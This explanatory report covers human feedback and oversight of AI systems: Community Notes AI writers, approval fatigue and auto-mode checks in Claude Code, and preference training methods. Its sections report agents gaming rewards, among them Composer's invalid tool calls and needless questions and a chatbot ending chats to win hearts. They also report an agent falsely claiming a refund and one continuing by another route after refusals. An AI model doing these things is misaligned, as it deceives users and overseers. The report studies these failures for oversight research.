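In May 2026, the publication Indicator reported that eight AI writers, which it described as anonymous, had produced 50.3% of visible notes. It later emerged that X ran most of the leading accounts. By September, according to DiResta, the Community Writer's six accounts were producing more than 90% of all AI notes and 55% of all published notes.

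Miller and colleagues stress that the Community Writer uses the same public interface as its competitors and faces the same tests and quotas. But DiResta points out that X can search its own posts and run its own models for free, while outsiders have to pay. Few volunteers could afford to generate 240,000 drafts in a month.

Volunteers can still reject anything X's system writes, but their power is mostly a veto. If the Community Writer neglects a subject, someone else has to write the missing notes. Having a range of writers therefore matters even when ratings filter notes well.

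### Li and Bakker's field evaluation

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, tested their own AI writer on X between November 2025 and January 2026. It wrote 1,614 notes on 1,597 posts, and people wrote 1,332 notes on the same posts. Both had helped write the 2025 proposal with X staff, but they used X's public data and released the AI writer's code.

Raters scored the AI notes higher, but X published 13.07% of them, compared with 18.02% of the human notes. Li and Bakker attribute this to timing. X showed a post to AI writers only after enough users had flagged it, whereas people could write a note as soon as they saw the post. On posts with both kinds of note, 66% of the human notes came before the AI's. The median human note collected 51 ratings and the median AI note 22, and the bridging formula lowers the scores of notes with few ratings.

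To remove this handicap, the researchers recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post. These people seem to prefer the AI notes slightly. The AI notes averaged 0.21 and the human notes 0.18. Of the AI notes, 2.40% would have qualified for publication, compared with 1.89% of the human notes, a difference small enough to be chance. When the same person rated an AI note and a human note on the same post, they rated the two equally in 71.0% of pairs, the AI note higher in 15.8% and the human note higher in 13.2%.

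The preference was strongest among raters in the political centre and weakened towards both extremes, more steeply on the right. Raters were more likely to praise the AI notes for good sources and less likely to call them argumentative, but they were also more likely to call them unnecessary. That complaint appeared in 36.6% of negative or lukewarm ratings of AI notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes. The AI sometimes took a joke literally and corrected it.

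These ratings measure helpfulness, not truth. Raters marked AI and human notes as "incorrect" about equally often, which is reassuring only if they can recognise a mistake. Li and colleagues had warned in 2025 that AI writers might learn to produce polished notes that win approval without being accurate. Raters who prefer notes that look well sourced would reward such notes.

AI writers have since become faster. In June 2026, the median post in X's largest feed for AI writers was about three hours old. The Community Writer published first on 60% of the posts where another writer also proposed a note.

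### Good notes that never appear

A strict gate also stops good work. Laprevotte reports that X publishes only 9% of notes, on average 26 hours after the original post, when most of the post's eventual audience has already seen it. Many notes fail because too few people rate them. In June 2026, 54% of undecided notes had fewer than the ten ratings effectively needed for publication.

Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that had cleared X's other main requirements and found that a third would pass if they received more ratings like the ones they already had. But 44.3% of the older notes in this group received no ratings from established raters after the first day.

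The R Street Institute estimates that 7,040 AI notes lacked only enough ratings, and that 6,193 of them would succeed with more. This is probably too optimistic because it assumes that these notes are as good as those that received enough ratings for a verdict. As Miller and colleagues point out, volunteers may decline to rate a note because they don't find it helpful.

X may be able to publish more notes from existing ratings by changing its publication rule. In a replay of 857,256 notes, Laprevotte's rule, which compares a note's support with that of published notes, added 35,945 publications. A separate group of raters, sampled to represent the wider population, judged these about as helpful as the notes that only X's system had published. For notes that both systems published, the new rule was faster by a median of only 0.9 hours.

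More ratings would not settle the most partisan cases. *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* (DiResta, 2026) describes false claims that officials had rigged the vote count in the Los Angeles mayoral election. The Associated Press and law enforcement officials disputed the claims, and both people and AI writers proposed notes, but none of the notes passed. *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports a study by NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which Community Notes failed to flag 93.1% of false claims about the US midterm elections.

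Whether this drawback is acceptable depends on what happens when the gate blocks something. An unpublished note leaves a false post uncorrected. If the gate controls refunds, a customer who is owed money has to wait and will want an explanation.

### Approving an agent's actions one by one

Community Notes spreads each decision over many volunteers who choose what to rate. When an agent asks for permission to act, usually one person has to answer, often in the middle of other work. People can then stop paying close attention to what they are approving, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue.

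Claude Code users accepted 93% of its permission requests, according to that article. Anthropic's later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports 97%. A high rate doesn't prove carelessness, because a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% if only 3% of requests deserved refusal. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, perhaps because they find plans easier to judge than technical commands or have more opinions about them.

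Anthropic tested attention more directly with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks without knowing what the study measured. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

At a detection rate of 13.6%, reviewers checking all of the shop's 10,000 daily actions would catch about 14 of the 100 errors. Reviewers checking the ranked sample would catch 48 in a twentieth of the time, provided they stayed alert enough to spot 80% of the errors in it. Ranking may help them stay alert, because one in eight actions in the sample is wrong, compared with one in a hundred overall, and reviewers who regularly find errors have more reason to keep looking.

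The testers may have been less careful than real users because a bad command in the test environment could not destroy anything of theirs. Each person also saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people rather than tracking anyone's attention over time. Anthropic was also making the case for its own product, an automatic check called auto mode that blocked 89% of the same commands.

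Code review provides similar evidence. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers of agents' code approved more of it over time and wrote 28% fewer comments. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut back most on comments, which the paper describes as more typical of habit than of justified trust. However, it can't rule out that reviewers had learned the agents were reliable.

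Some approval requests don't give people enough information to make a decision. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports involving agents and users' files and found that user review had contributed to the problem in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the request was uninformative, for example because it showed a short command to run a script but not what the script would do. Someone who approves such a request has little idea of its consequences.

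Refusing a request may not stop the agent either. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) turned down several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the person could no longer tell whether it was respecting the limit. The paper also suggests that permission requests should show whether an action can be undone. In the kettle example, "Send $40 to this customer; the bank can't reverse it" would be more useful than the name of a payment function.

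In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for most Claude Code subscribers. It allows routine actions and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. In an earlier test, the system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions but missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond its instructions. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes. They might review these changes better with fewer requests to answer, and a company could test this by planting errors for them to catch.

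### Taking over from an agent

Takeover avoids constant requests by calling on people only when something seems wrong. Waymo's driverless taxis use a form of it. When a car can't interpret a situation, such as an unusual road closure, it can send a question to a remote worker who views its camera feeds. The worker answers the question or suggests a path, but the car still does the driving. If advice isn't enough, Waymo can send someone to move the car.

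When Claude Code's auto mode blocks an action, the agent first looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the system returns to asking the user for approval. If no user is present, the agent stops instead.

Someone has to be free when a call comes in, so average workload is a poor guide to staffing. Suppose 100 of the shop's runs need a person each day, at random times around the clock, and each takes ten minutes on average. That is less than 17 hours of work, but with one person on duty, 69% of calls would arrive while that person was busy. By a standard queueing formula, a second person would reduce that share to about 18% and a third to about 4%. The shop could get by with fewer people if the agent can pause safely, since a refund request can wait half an hour, unlike a taxi stopped across a junction.

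A person who takes over also needs to know what the agent has already done. If the log records only that the agent "resolved the payment issue", she may issue a second refund. She needs the customer's request, the payment system's response and the reason for the call, preferably in a form she can read while the customer waits.

Runs that fail without raising an alarm never reach her. An agent that falsely reports a completed refund, like one in the airline runs Advani examined, would not normally request help. Unless the customer complains or another system detects the missing payment, the shop will find these errors only by reviewing runs afterwards.

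## How ratings are turned into changes in the agent

When a reviewer catches an agent falsely reporting a refund, the shop can send the customer her money. To keep the agent from doing it again, the shop also has to work out what to change in the agent and check that the change doesn't break anything else.

### From a logged run to a new release

In November 2026, Microsoft described an update cycle for agents on its Foundry platform, with a refund agent among the examples. A scheduled review or a drop in quality scores starts the cycle. The team first rules out problems that no change to the agent would fix, such as a payment system outage. Software then samples recent runs, filters out repetitive ones and removes private content, and people review the labels. An optimiser tries different instructions, tool descriptions and models and proposes a new version. An engineer reviews the proposal,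 and the new version must pass tests on tasks the optimiser had no access to. It receives only some conversations at first. The optimiser was still in preview that month, according to InfoQ's *Microsoft Foundry Adds an Optimization Loop for Production Agents* (2026).

A random sample of runs contains many easy ones, but picking runs with low scores can skew the sample. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that people chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. When the team picked the conversations with the lowest average reward scores, they got four times too many role-play and romantic ones, because longer conversations scored lower whatever their quality. It worked better to generate several replies to each message and pick the messages where the scores varied most. The shop could similarly look for complaints that its agent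 handles well on some attempts and badly on others.

The developer then has to decide which ratings to trust. In one of Meta's experiments, three people compared each pair of replies. Before training on these comparisons, a reward model predicted 66.8% of the unanimous choices in a test. This rose to 70.9% after training only on unanimous pairs, and to 71.0% after training on one randomly chosen person's answer for each pair. But when the researchers tested the same models against one person's answers, training seemed to make almost no difference. A company can therefore often have one person rate each training example and several people rate each test example. Nie and colleagues caution that the raters were judging which reply was more engaging, and that factual tasks may need stricter agreement.

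Tests before release should use cases from after the training period, since the agent will face new ones. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a content-screening system that is trained on one batch of data and tested on the next month's. The new version then runs in a shadow test, where it processes live cases but can't act on them. It replaces the old version only if it improves the target measures without breaching fixed safety limits.

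Meta's twelfth version shows why a company also needs to compare versions live, by giving the new one to randomly chosen users. On users' conversations, a reward model scored the new version's replies above the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually large lead. On conversations from internal testing, this win rate was only 43.7%. When real users tried the new version, engagement per active user fell by 2.9%. The agent had learned to get high scores from the reward model rather than to please people. The team now treats a win rate above 65%, or a large gap between the two win rates, as a warning. Engagement is also a questionable target, since people may talk longer to a character that flatters them.

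### What a developer can change

Training changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. A developer can often fix a fault faster by changing another part of the system instead.

| What changes | A possible fix for the cracked-lid refund | Usual time to take effect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output filter | Hold refunds for cracked lids until a person approves them | Minutes | Remove the rule |
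| Stored instructions or memory | Add "The policy excludes cracked lids" | Seconds to minutes | Restore the earlier text |
| Searchable documents | Add the current policy and delete last year's | Minutes to hours | Restore the earlier collection |
| Search model | Train it to rank the current policy first | Days to weeks | Restore the earlier model |
| Model weights | Train the agent on runs that apply the policy correctly | Hours to months | Restore the earlier weights |

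A correction can change an agent's output immediately and also be used to retrain it later. In *Incremental Summarization for Customer Support via Progressive Note-Taking and Agent Feedback* (2025), support staff edit AI-written notes while they help a customer. The system includes each edit in its next prompt, so later notes in that conversation reflect it. For retraining, the developers keep only edits that clearly improve the note, because some edits reflect one person's taste or the needs of one case.

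Changes to an agent's instructions are quick to make and easy to reverse. Microsoft (2026) says a typical run of its optimiser takes a few minutes, and each proposed version comes with a list of differences and a way to roll it back. Filtering what users see can also have a large effect. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) reports that when the programming assistant stopped repeating suggestions that users had ignored, each user dismissed 22.4% fewer suggestions, although the model stayed the same.

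A model's weights are harder to repair than its written instructions. A company can delete one bad instruction and keep the rest, but removing the effect of one bad rating usually means training again without it. The company can also restore an earlier version of the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o in about a day, but it then loses the update's improvements too. Retraining makes most sense for behaviour that is hard to write down as a rule, such as when to apologise. If an agent gave a wrong refund because nobody had uploaded the shop's refund policy, uploading it is the better fix.

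### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation is a way to train a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced it. Training tries to make the following number, called the loss, as small as possible on average over all pairs:

loss = −log σ( β × [ log( π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − log( π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ] )

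The symbols mean:

- x is the task, here the customer's complaint about her kettle.
- y_w is the output the rater preferred (the "winner") and y_l is the one she rejected (the "loser").
- π(y | x) is the probability that the model in training produces output y for task x.
- π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for a reference model, normally a frozen copy from before this training.
- log is the natural logarithm.
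- σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) turns any number into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry model.
- β is a positive number that sets how closely the model must stay to the reference. A larger β keeps it closer, so this β is the inverse of the one in the earlier formula for sycophancy.

In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback, a developer maximises a reward r minus the usual penalty for drifting from the reference. The ideal model's probability for each output is then the reference probability multiplied by exp(r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Rafailov and colleagues invert this formula to calculate an output's reward from how much more likely the model has become to produce it, as β × log(π/π_ref) plus a constant that is the same for every output to that task. The constant cancels because Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards, so the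 agent can serve as its own reward model.

In run A of the earlier preference pair, the agent asked the customer to confirm that she wanted a refund. In run B, it issued the refund immediately. The rater preferred run A. The table shows how training on this pair changes the model when β = 0.5.

| Change in the model since training began | Predicted chance that a rater prefers A | Loss | Relative strength of the next push |
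|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| A is twice as likely, B half as likely | 67% | 0.41 | 0.33 |
| A is half as likely, B twice as likely | 33% | 1.10 | 0.67 |

Each update adjusts the model's weights to make run A, which the rater preferred, more likely and run B less likely. The update shrinks as the model shifts toward run A and grows if it shifts toward run B. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this scaling, the model could degenerate.

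A single pair doesn't show why A was better. If A also had a longer closing message, training will make long messages a little more likely too. To teach the model that confirmation is what matters, the developer needs many pairs in which other features vary.

The loss also depends only on how much the probability of A changes relative to that of B. If A became half as likely and B one eighth as likely, the loss would be 0.41, the same as in the second row of the table. The lost probability would have gone to other behaviour, perhaps runs in which the agent refuses every refund. A developer therefore can't rely on a falling loss and has to test what the agent does.

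### Corrections and reward models

Raters can also write out what the agent should have done, and the developer can train the model to produce that through supervised fine-tuning. The loss is −log π(y | x), where y is the corrected run. This helps when both runs in a pair were wrong, because training on a preference between them would only teach the agent to make the less bad mistake. But it raises the probability of the correction by lowering the total probability of all other outputs, without singling out the refund that broke the policy. GitHub said it added reinforcement learning to Copilot's training partly because good examples alone can't explicitly teach a model what makes a suggestion bad.

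Reinforcement learning with a reward model lets the agent learn from new attempts, so it can find a better way to handle the kettle complaint than any the raters saw. However, the developer has to run several models and generate those attempts. Direct preference optimisation normally works from a fixed set of pairs, which takes less computation, but the pairs become less useful once the agent stops making the mistakes in them.

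Rafailov and colleagues found that their method, direct preference optimisation, matched or outperformed the standard reinforcement learning approach on controlling sentiment, summarising and answering single messages. Their models had at most 6 billion parameters, and none of these tasks resembles a long agent run. At Meta, Nie and colleagues tested two methods on live users that both train on the model's fresh replies. Breadth of engagement was 1.52% higher with a model trained on scores for a whole group of replies than with one trained on preferred and rejected replies. The team also uses ordinary direct preference optimisation as a small patch for urgent safety and style problems, between supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

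### Airbnb's pilot in full

Zhao and colleagues combined several of these updates in one system at Airbnb. The 40 support staff in their pilot answered customers by message, usually with hours to reply. Across more than 5,000 cases, they chose between two drafts, decided whether to use one, marked which of the documents behind the drafts were relevant, and noted any documents that were missing. Their ratings of the drafts trained the model that writes replies, and their ratings of the documents trained the search system.

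Each person rated about 11 cases a day. The median times for the four ratings add up to just under six minutes per case, so a day's ratings would take roughly an hour. Zhao and colleagues report that these workers were still about as productive as coworkers who did no rating.

Before the pilot cut the update cycle from three months to weeks, updates relied on people rating past and simulated conversations, mostly in spreadsheets. The researchers compared these offline ratings with live ones by training models on each and testing the models on recent cases from the live system.

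| Measure | Before | Trained on offline ratings | Trained on live ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness of replies | 0.658 | 0.691 | 0.713 |
| Correctness of replies | 0.851 | 0.868 | 0.882 |
| Citation score (overlap with sources staff cited) | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.134 |
| Share of relevant documents found in the top 75 results | 0.634 | 0.670 | 0.708 |
| Share of the top 8 results that were relevant | 0.357 | 0.394 | 0.410 |

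Offline ratings alone account for 60% of the gain in helpfulness, so having ratings mattered more than collecting them live. The test may also favour the live ratings, because its cases came from the same system. In direct comparisons, people preferred the updated system's reply 60.1% of the time and the original's 33.3%. The rate at which staff used the drafts rose by 4.5%.

Filtering the examples improved search and citations but hardly changed helpfulness or correctness. An AI judge removed examples in which the reply ignored its instructions or the rating conflicted with what the staff member had told the customer. This removed 14.3% of the examples for the search system and 34.5% of those for the reply model. With the filter, the share of relevant documents found rose from 0.670 to 0.708, and the citation score rose from 0.112 to 0.131. The unfiltered search and citation scores are identical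 to those for offline ratings, so the apparent advantage of live ratings on these measures may come largely from the filter.

Training on preferences alone made the model's citations less accurate. Adding a second filter, whether staff used a draft, prevented this. When a rater picks the clearer of two drafts, her choice doesn't reward the model for citing the right document. She probably checks a draft more carefully when deciding whether to send it.

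Staff could usually wait to rate until they had answered the customer. In a test on about 2,000 cases, the delay had little effect on three of the four ratings. But on the missing-documents rating, reviewers agreed with 76.5% of immediate ratings and only 63.9% of delayed ones, probably because people forget what they had to look up.

The helpfulness scores combine an evaluator trained on experts' preferences with GPT-4's answers to seven yes-or-no prompts, and each part agrees with experts about 80% of the time. A difference of 0.022 between live and offline ratings is therefore weak evidence that customers would notice. The gain also depends on the starting model. The same training raised helpfulness from 0.373 to 0.636 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, but only from 0.632 to 0.644 for one with 70 billion. The pilot was too short to show whether staff would tire of rating or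 whether more rounds would bring further gains.

### Forgetting and the mix of old and new data

A model can lose old skills when a developer trains it only on new data, which is called forgetting. All of a model's skills share the same weights, so changes that improve one skill can weaken another. If the shop trained its agent only on January's ratings, which might mostly concern unwanted presents, the agent could get worse at handling complaints about broken kettles.

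The usual remedy is to include old examples in each round. In Airbnb's pilot, a mix of old and new ratings improved the relevance of the top eight search results by 8% on older cases and by 4% even on recent ones, the kind the new ratings covered, compared with new ratings alone. For the reply model, Zhao and colleagues used equal amounts of old and new data.

Meta's reward models show that both old and new ratings are necessary. A model trained on data up to November 2024 predicted 61.9% of choices in the December batch. Retraining on all the data, including December's, raised this to 74.2%. The retrained model also predicted 74.2% of choices in the September batch, slightly more than the 72.5% predicted by the model trained when that batch was new. Nie and colleagues credit this partly to keeping the rating instructions consistent, so that old and new ratings didn't contradict each other.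 A shop that changes its returns policy, for example, would have to discard or redo its old refund ratings.

Recent conversations are more useful for reinforcement learning than old ones. Nie and colleagues trained the same model on messages from conversations with the latest version and, separately, on messages from conversations with earlier versions. Training on the recent conversations led to 10.6% more engagement per active user, perhaps because they contained the situations that the current model encounters.

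### What users' behaviour can teach

Paid ratings are slow to collect, and ordinary use of a popular product produces far more evidence. Users know what they wanted, but the developer has to guess what their behaviour means, whereas paid raters can compare two outputs, follow instructions and explain their choices.

| What the user does | Obvious interpretation | Another possible explanation |
|---|---|---|
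| Clicks to accept a suggestion | It was right | She hasn't checked it yet |
| Edits the result | Her version is better | She settled for a quick workaround |
| Retries or complains | The answer was bad | Her first request was unclear |
| Clicks a thumbs-up or heart | The answer was good | She is ending a friendly conversation |

Edits contain the most information because they show what the user wanted instead. *Echo* (Dong, Liang et al., 2026) used them to train a code-completion model at Tencent. The software waits until a programmer has finished with a gap in the code, then treats the code she left there as the correct completion. A language model trims this to what she needed when the suggestion was made. Further checks remove faulty code, passwords and personal information. The training set also includes cases where the model should suggest nothing, at a ratio of one to ten, because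 too many would make it reluctant to suggest anything.

Over five months of improvements to this process, the share of suggestions that Tencent's programmers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, while the share of all code that came from the model rose only from 35.2% to 38.3%. Acceptance can rise partly because a model has learned to withhold low-confidence suggestions, which interrupts programmers less but doesn't write more code for them. Dong and colleagues also acknowledge that a programmer's final version may be a compromise rather than the best solution, and a model trained on it would learn the programmer's shortcuts.

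Clicks can train a model to make that choice between speaking and staying silent. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a tool that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25 and silence 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for making a suggestion is

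0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model gains by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The company releases a new version and collects the responses to it within two hours, because the method needs data from the version it is training. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted almost exactly as many suggestions as before, and the benefit was that they had fewer bad ones to reject.

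### Failures in training on users' behaviour

The same company trains its coding agent, Composer, on users' responses and can release a new version every five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues test each version before release. In a live comparison, the agent's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

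They also report two ways in which Composer learned to avoid bad scores. The training system originally discarded runs with invalid tool calls, such as a badly formed command to read a file. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those failures never counted against it. The developers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, Composer began asking unnecessary questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. The developers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward. Similarly, a refund agent could learn to pass every difficult customer to support staff if the shop rated only completed refunds.

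Reactions such as hearts are much rarer than clicks on suggestions. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Meta's chatbot to win "love" reactions, which users gave to about 0.1% of its messages. They combined this reward with rewards for helpfulness and safety based on the judgements of trained annotators. The table compares two versions with a baseline that had no reward for love reactions.

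| Weight on love reactions | Change in love reactions from users | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot learned to end conversations. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the third sometimes said goodbye in message after message. The 28% rise in hearts was also small in absolute terms, from 1 message in 1,000 to about 1.3. The model that predicted hearts was also poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

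Meta's character team found similar biases in thumbs-up reactions, so it limited their role in training. The main reward comes from paid annotators' preferences. Predictions of users' reactions only help choose which of several generated replies the model should learn from, so reinforcement learning can't directly optimize the model for those predictions.

*Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes a training method that leaves users' clicks out of the reward. An AI judge grades the suggestions during training, and live comparisons then check the model against users' behaviour. This avoids OpenAI's mistake with GPT-4o, which was trained and tested on the same kind of click. In one comparison, users of the new model and an adjusted editor dismissed 10.1% fewer suggestions, but the difference was not statistically significant after a correction for testing many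 measures. Users also appeared to accept and keep slightly less of the suggested code, though that could also have been chance.

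## Whether agents improve over time

A live comparison like GitHub's can show that one version of an agent does better than the last, but not that people's ratings caused the improvement, because developers usually change several things between versions. It also can't show that another round of ratings would bring another gain.

A company that says human feedback makes its agent better could mean any of three things. Feedback may improve the work that people rated, such as a single message to a customer. It may improve the agent's later work, such as its replies to the next hundred customers. Or the agent may keep improving as the company repeatedly collects new ratings and retrains it.

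| Claim | What to measure | What to compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback improves the rated work | The corrected message | A second draft that the agent writes without seeing the feedback |
| Feedback improves later work | Replies to new complaints, with no feedback in view | The same base model with the same training except for the ratings |
| The gain lasts over repeated rounds | Every version's results on one fixed set of complaints | A version that gets as many updates but no new ratings after the first round |

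These comparisons matter because an agent's results can improve for reasons unrelated to the ratings. Suppose the shop's agent resolves 90% of simple complaints and 50% of difficult ones. If half of January's complaints are simple, it will resolve 70% of that month's total. If three quarters of June's are simple, it will resolve 80%, even though nobody has changed the agent. Moving to a newer base model could produce the same rise. The shop can rule out easier complaints as the cause by testing both versions of the agent on the same complaints. It can rule out a better base model by training the new model with and without the ratings and comparing the results.

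### Collaborative Notes on X

X has a complete public record of people correcting one AI's drafts. In February 2026 it introduced Collaborative Notes, in which its Grok model drafts a note after an experienced note writer flags a post. Volunteers rate the draft and can suggest changes in their own words. Once a draft has at least five ratings, the bridging formula can score it, and the system decides whether to write a new version. The system readily replaces notes that raters found unhelpful but rarely changes those they found helpful.

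*How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (De, Slaughter and colleagues, University of Washington, 2026) analysed all 19,146 versions of collaborative notes written up to 5 May 2026, which covered 10,600 posts and had attracted 211,850 ratings and suggestions. On average, the last version of a note scored higher than the first, and notes with seven or more versions gained the most. But only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes by AI alone and 9.0% of notes by people alone. If the 1.8% counts every version separately, including replaced drafts, it understates the share of posts that got a helpful note, though that share could be no higher than about 3.3%.

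The most common suggestions challenged a claim (40.1%), argued about whether the post needed a note (21.4%) or asked for more context (15.7%). Nearly half of suggestions contained neither a link nor a checkable claim. The system adopted 37.7% of the suggestions that criticised a source and 31.3% of those about wording or format, but only 1.2% of those that expressed a moral judgement.

De and colleagues examined 285 revisions that adopted at least one suggestion. Challenges to a claim were associated with a 0.085 increase in a note's score, comments on whether a note was needed with a 0.086 increase, and editorial changes with a 0.081 increase. These gains are useful because a note needs a score of 0.40 to be published. Criticism of sources had no clear effect, even though the system adopted it most often. Revisions gained less when they used suggestions from people at the political extremes,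 which is consistent with a scoring formula that rewards agreement between opposing sides.

### How much of the gain comes from the feedback

De and colleagues also report a gain from a note's first version to its highest-scoring one, but this comparison exaggerates the improvement. Suppose five versions of a note are equally good, and chance typically moves each score up or down by 0.1. The highest score will still be about 0.12 above the first on average, which is more than the gain linked to any kind of suggestion.

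Comparing the first version with the last avoids this problem, but luck can still make revisions look better than they are. The system is more likely to rewrite a note with a low score, and some scores are low by chance. In those cases, the next version will tend to score higher even if the text is no better. In the 285 revisions, a note that started 0.1 lower gained about 0.067 more. De and colleagues take this as a sign that weaker notes have more room to improve, but luck would produce the same pattern.

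The notes with long chains of revisions aren't a random sample either. A note that people like early on usually stops changing, so those with seven versions mostly started badly or covered a developing story. Grok might also have improved some of them without any suggestions, by rewriting them when more facts were available.

Different versions also had different raters. Of the people who rated a note's first version, 40.9% rated the second, 30.5% the third and 21.7% the fifth. X tells contributors whether the system used their suggestions, so many of those who return may be pleased to see their own changes. X could test the effect of suggestions by having Grok write two revisions of the same note, one with the suggestions and one without, and showing each to a random half of the raters.

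The low publication rate is equally poor evidence that feedback makes notes worse. Of the posts with a collaborative note, 76.5% had no other kind of note, possibly because those posts were harder to check or fewer people cared about them. Collaborative notes had a median of five raters across all their versions, compared with 12 for AI notes and 23 for human ones. Since a note effectively needs ten ratings to be published, at least half of the collaborative notes had almost no chance of publication, however good they were.

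Revising notes makes this shortage worse because X treats each new version as a separate note that has to collect its own ratings. De and colleagues suggest carrying some of the earlier ratings forward. X could measure how much opinion shifted among people who rated both versions, then use that shift to estimate how people who rated only the earlier version would rate the new one.

### Improvement that outlasts the feedback

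A model can often improve its answer after reading a complaint about it, but *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) points out that the improvement disappears once the feedback is no longer in the model's input. If one customer asks a shop's agent for a shorter message, the agent shortens it but still sends the next customer the long version. The developer also has to decide how widely to apply a correction, since a customer who wants a short reply about a kettle may want a detailed one about a gas cooker.

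*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a way to make such improvements last. The method compares a model's original answer with how it would have responded had it already seen the user's next message, and trains it towards the second response. After training on real conversations from the WildChat collection, models did better on standard instruction-following tests without losing other abilities. The tests contain new tasks, so the higher scores are evidence that the models do better in later work.

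The online retailer JD.com has tried a similar method on a shopping agent that searches for products and recommends them. In *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents*, Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026) first train the agent on conversations that ended in a purchase. The agent ranks the available products and earns a reward of 1 if it puts the purchased product first, 0.63 if second and 0.29 if tenth. A language model then reads what customers said after each recommendation and picks out complaints and new requirements. A copy of the agent that can see these remarks judges the agent's new replies word by word, which shows the agent what it should have said.

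Zhang and colleagues report that their method produced better recommendations and more helpful replies than other training methods, and they didn't pay anyone to label the conversations. But the purchase reward comes only from conversations that ended in a sale, so the agent can't learn from it when a customer would be better off buying nothing.

A fair test also needs users whose data the developer didn't train on. Tencent's code-completion model learned from the edits of its own programmers, so it might have picked up little more than their habits. Dong and colleagues gave it to outside users, who accepted 37.6% of its suggestions, compared with 25.0% for a model of the same size without this training. The share of all code that came from the model rose less, from 36.1% to 40.6%. Airbnb's pilot came closer to isolating the effect of ratings, because Zhao and colleagues used the same cases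 to test models trained on different ratings.

### Repeated rounds in real products

Developers were already retraining models on fresh ratings in 2022, when Anthropic was updating its assistant about once a week. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, explain that Anthropic's reward models had been unreliable on high-scoring answers because they had been trained on too few such answers. In 2023, Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models in several rounds and its BlenderBot 3x chatbot on people's conversations with an earlier version. These developers were trying to build better models, not to measure how much each round of ratings contributed.

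Meta's AI characters provide a longer series, with 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. Before the public launch, Nie and colleagues had people compare several versions with the same rival, GPT-4o. People preferred Meta's third version 37.4% of the time and its seventh 46.2%. After the launch, seven of the eight new versions increased engagement in week-long tests on randomly chosen users. Version 14, for example, increased the breadth of engagement (how regularly people used it) by 8.8% and the depth (how much its users used it) by 11.2%.

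Random assignment rules out easier conversations as the reason for the new versions' gains. But some of the gains may not come from new ratings, because the team also changed its training method and added image generation. The 70-billion-parameter model that users talked to also learned from a 405-billion-parameter model's replies, which could have improved it without new ratings. A week is also too short to tell whether users liked a version because it was better or because it was new.

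Other companies' results are less informative about repeated rounds. At Tencent, acceptance rose for five months, but Dong and colleagues did their main training on a fixed set of 50,000 examples while they improved how they selected and cleaned the data. Cursor updates its coding agent, Composer, very often, but that doesn't show that later rounds help as much as the first.

### Five generations without human raters

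The clearest improvement over several rounds comes from an experiment in which a program checked the solutions. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes giving a small language model 1,000 puzzles of each of three kinds, such as rearranging stacks of blocks or pushing boxes through a maze. The researchers trained each new generation of the model on the correct solutions from all previous generations, keeping only the shortest solution to each puzzle.

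After five generations, the model solved about three times as many block and box puzzles as at the start, and five times as many puzzles about planning routes for Mars rovers. Most of the gain came in the first three generations. The researchers tested each generation on the same puzzles that supplied its training data, so the model may have memorized some of its earlier solutions. But memorization doesn't explain all of the improvement, because later generations also solved puzzles that needed much longer plans. In the block puzzles, the first model mostly found plans of up to 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many of up to 35.

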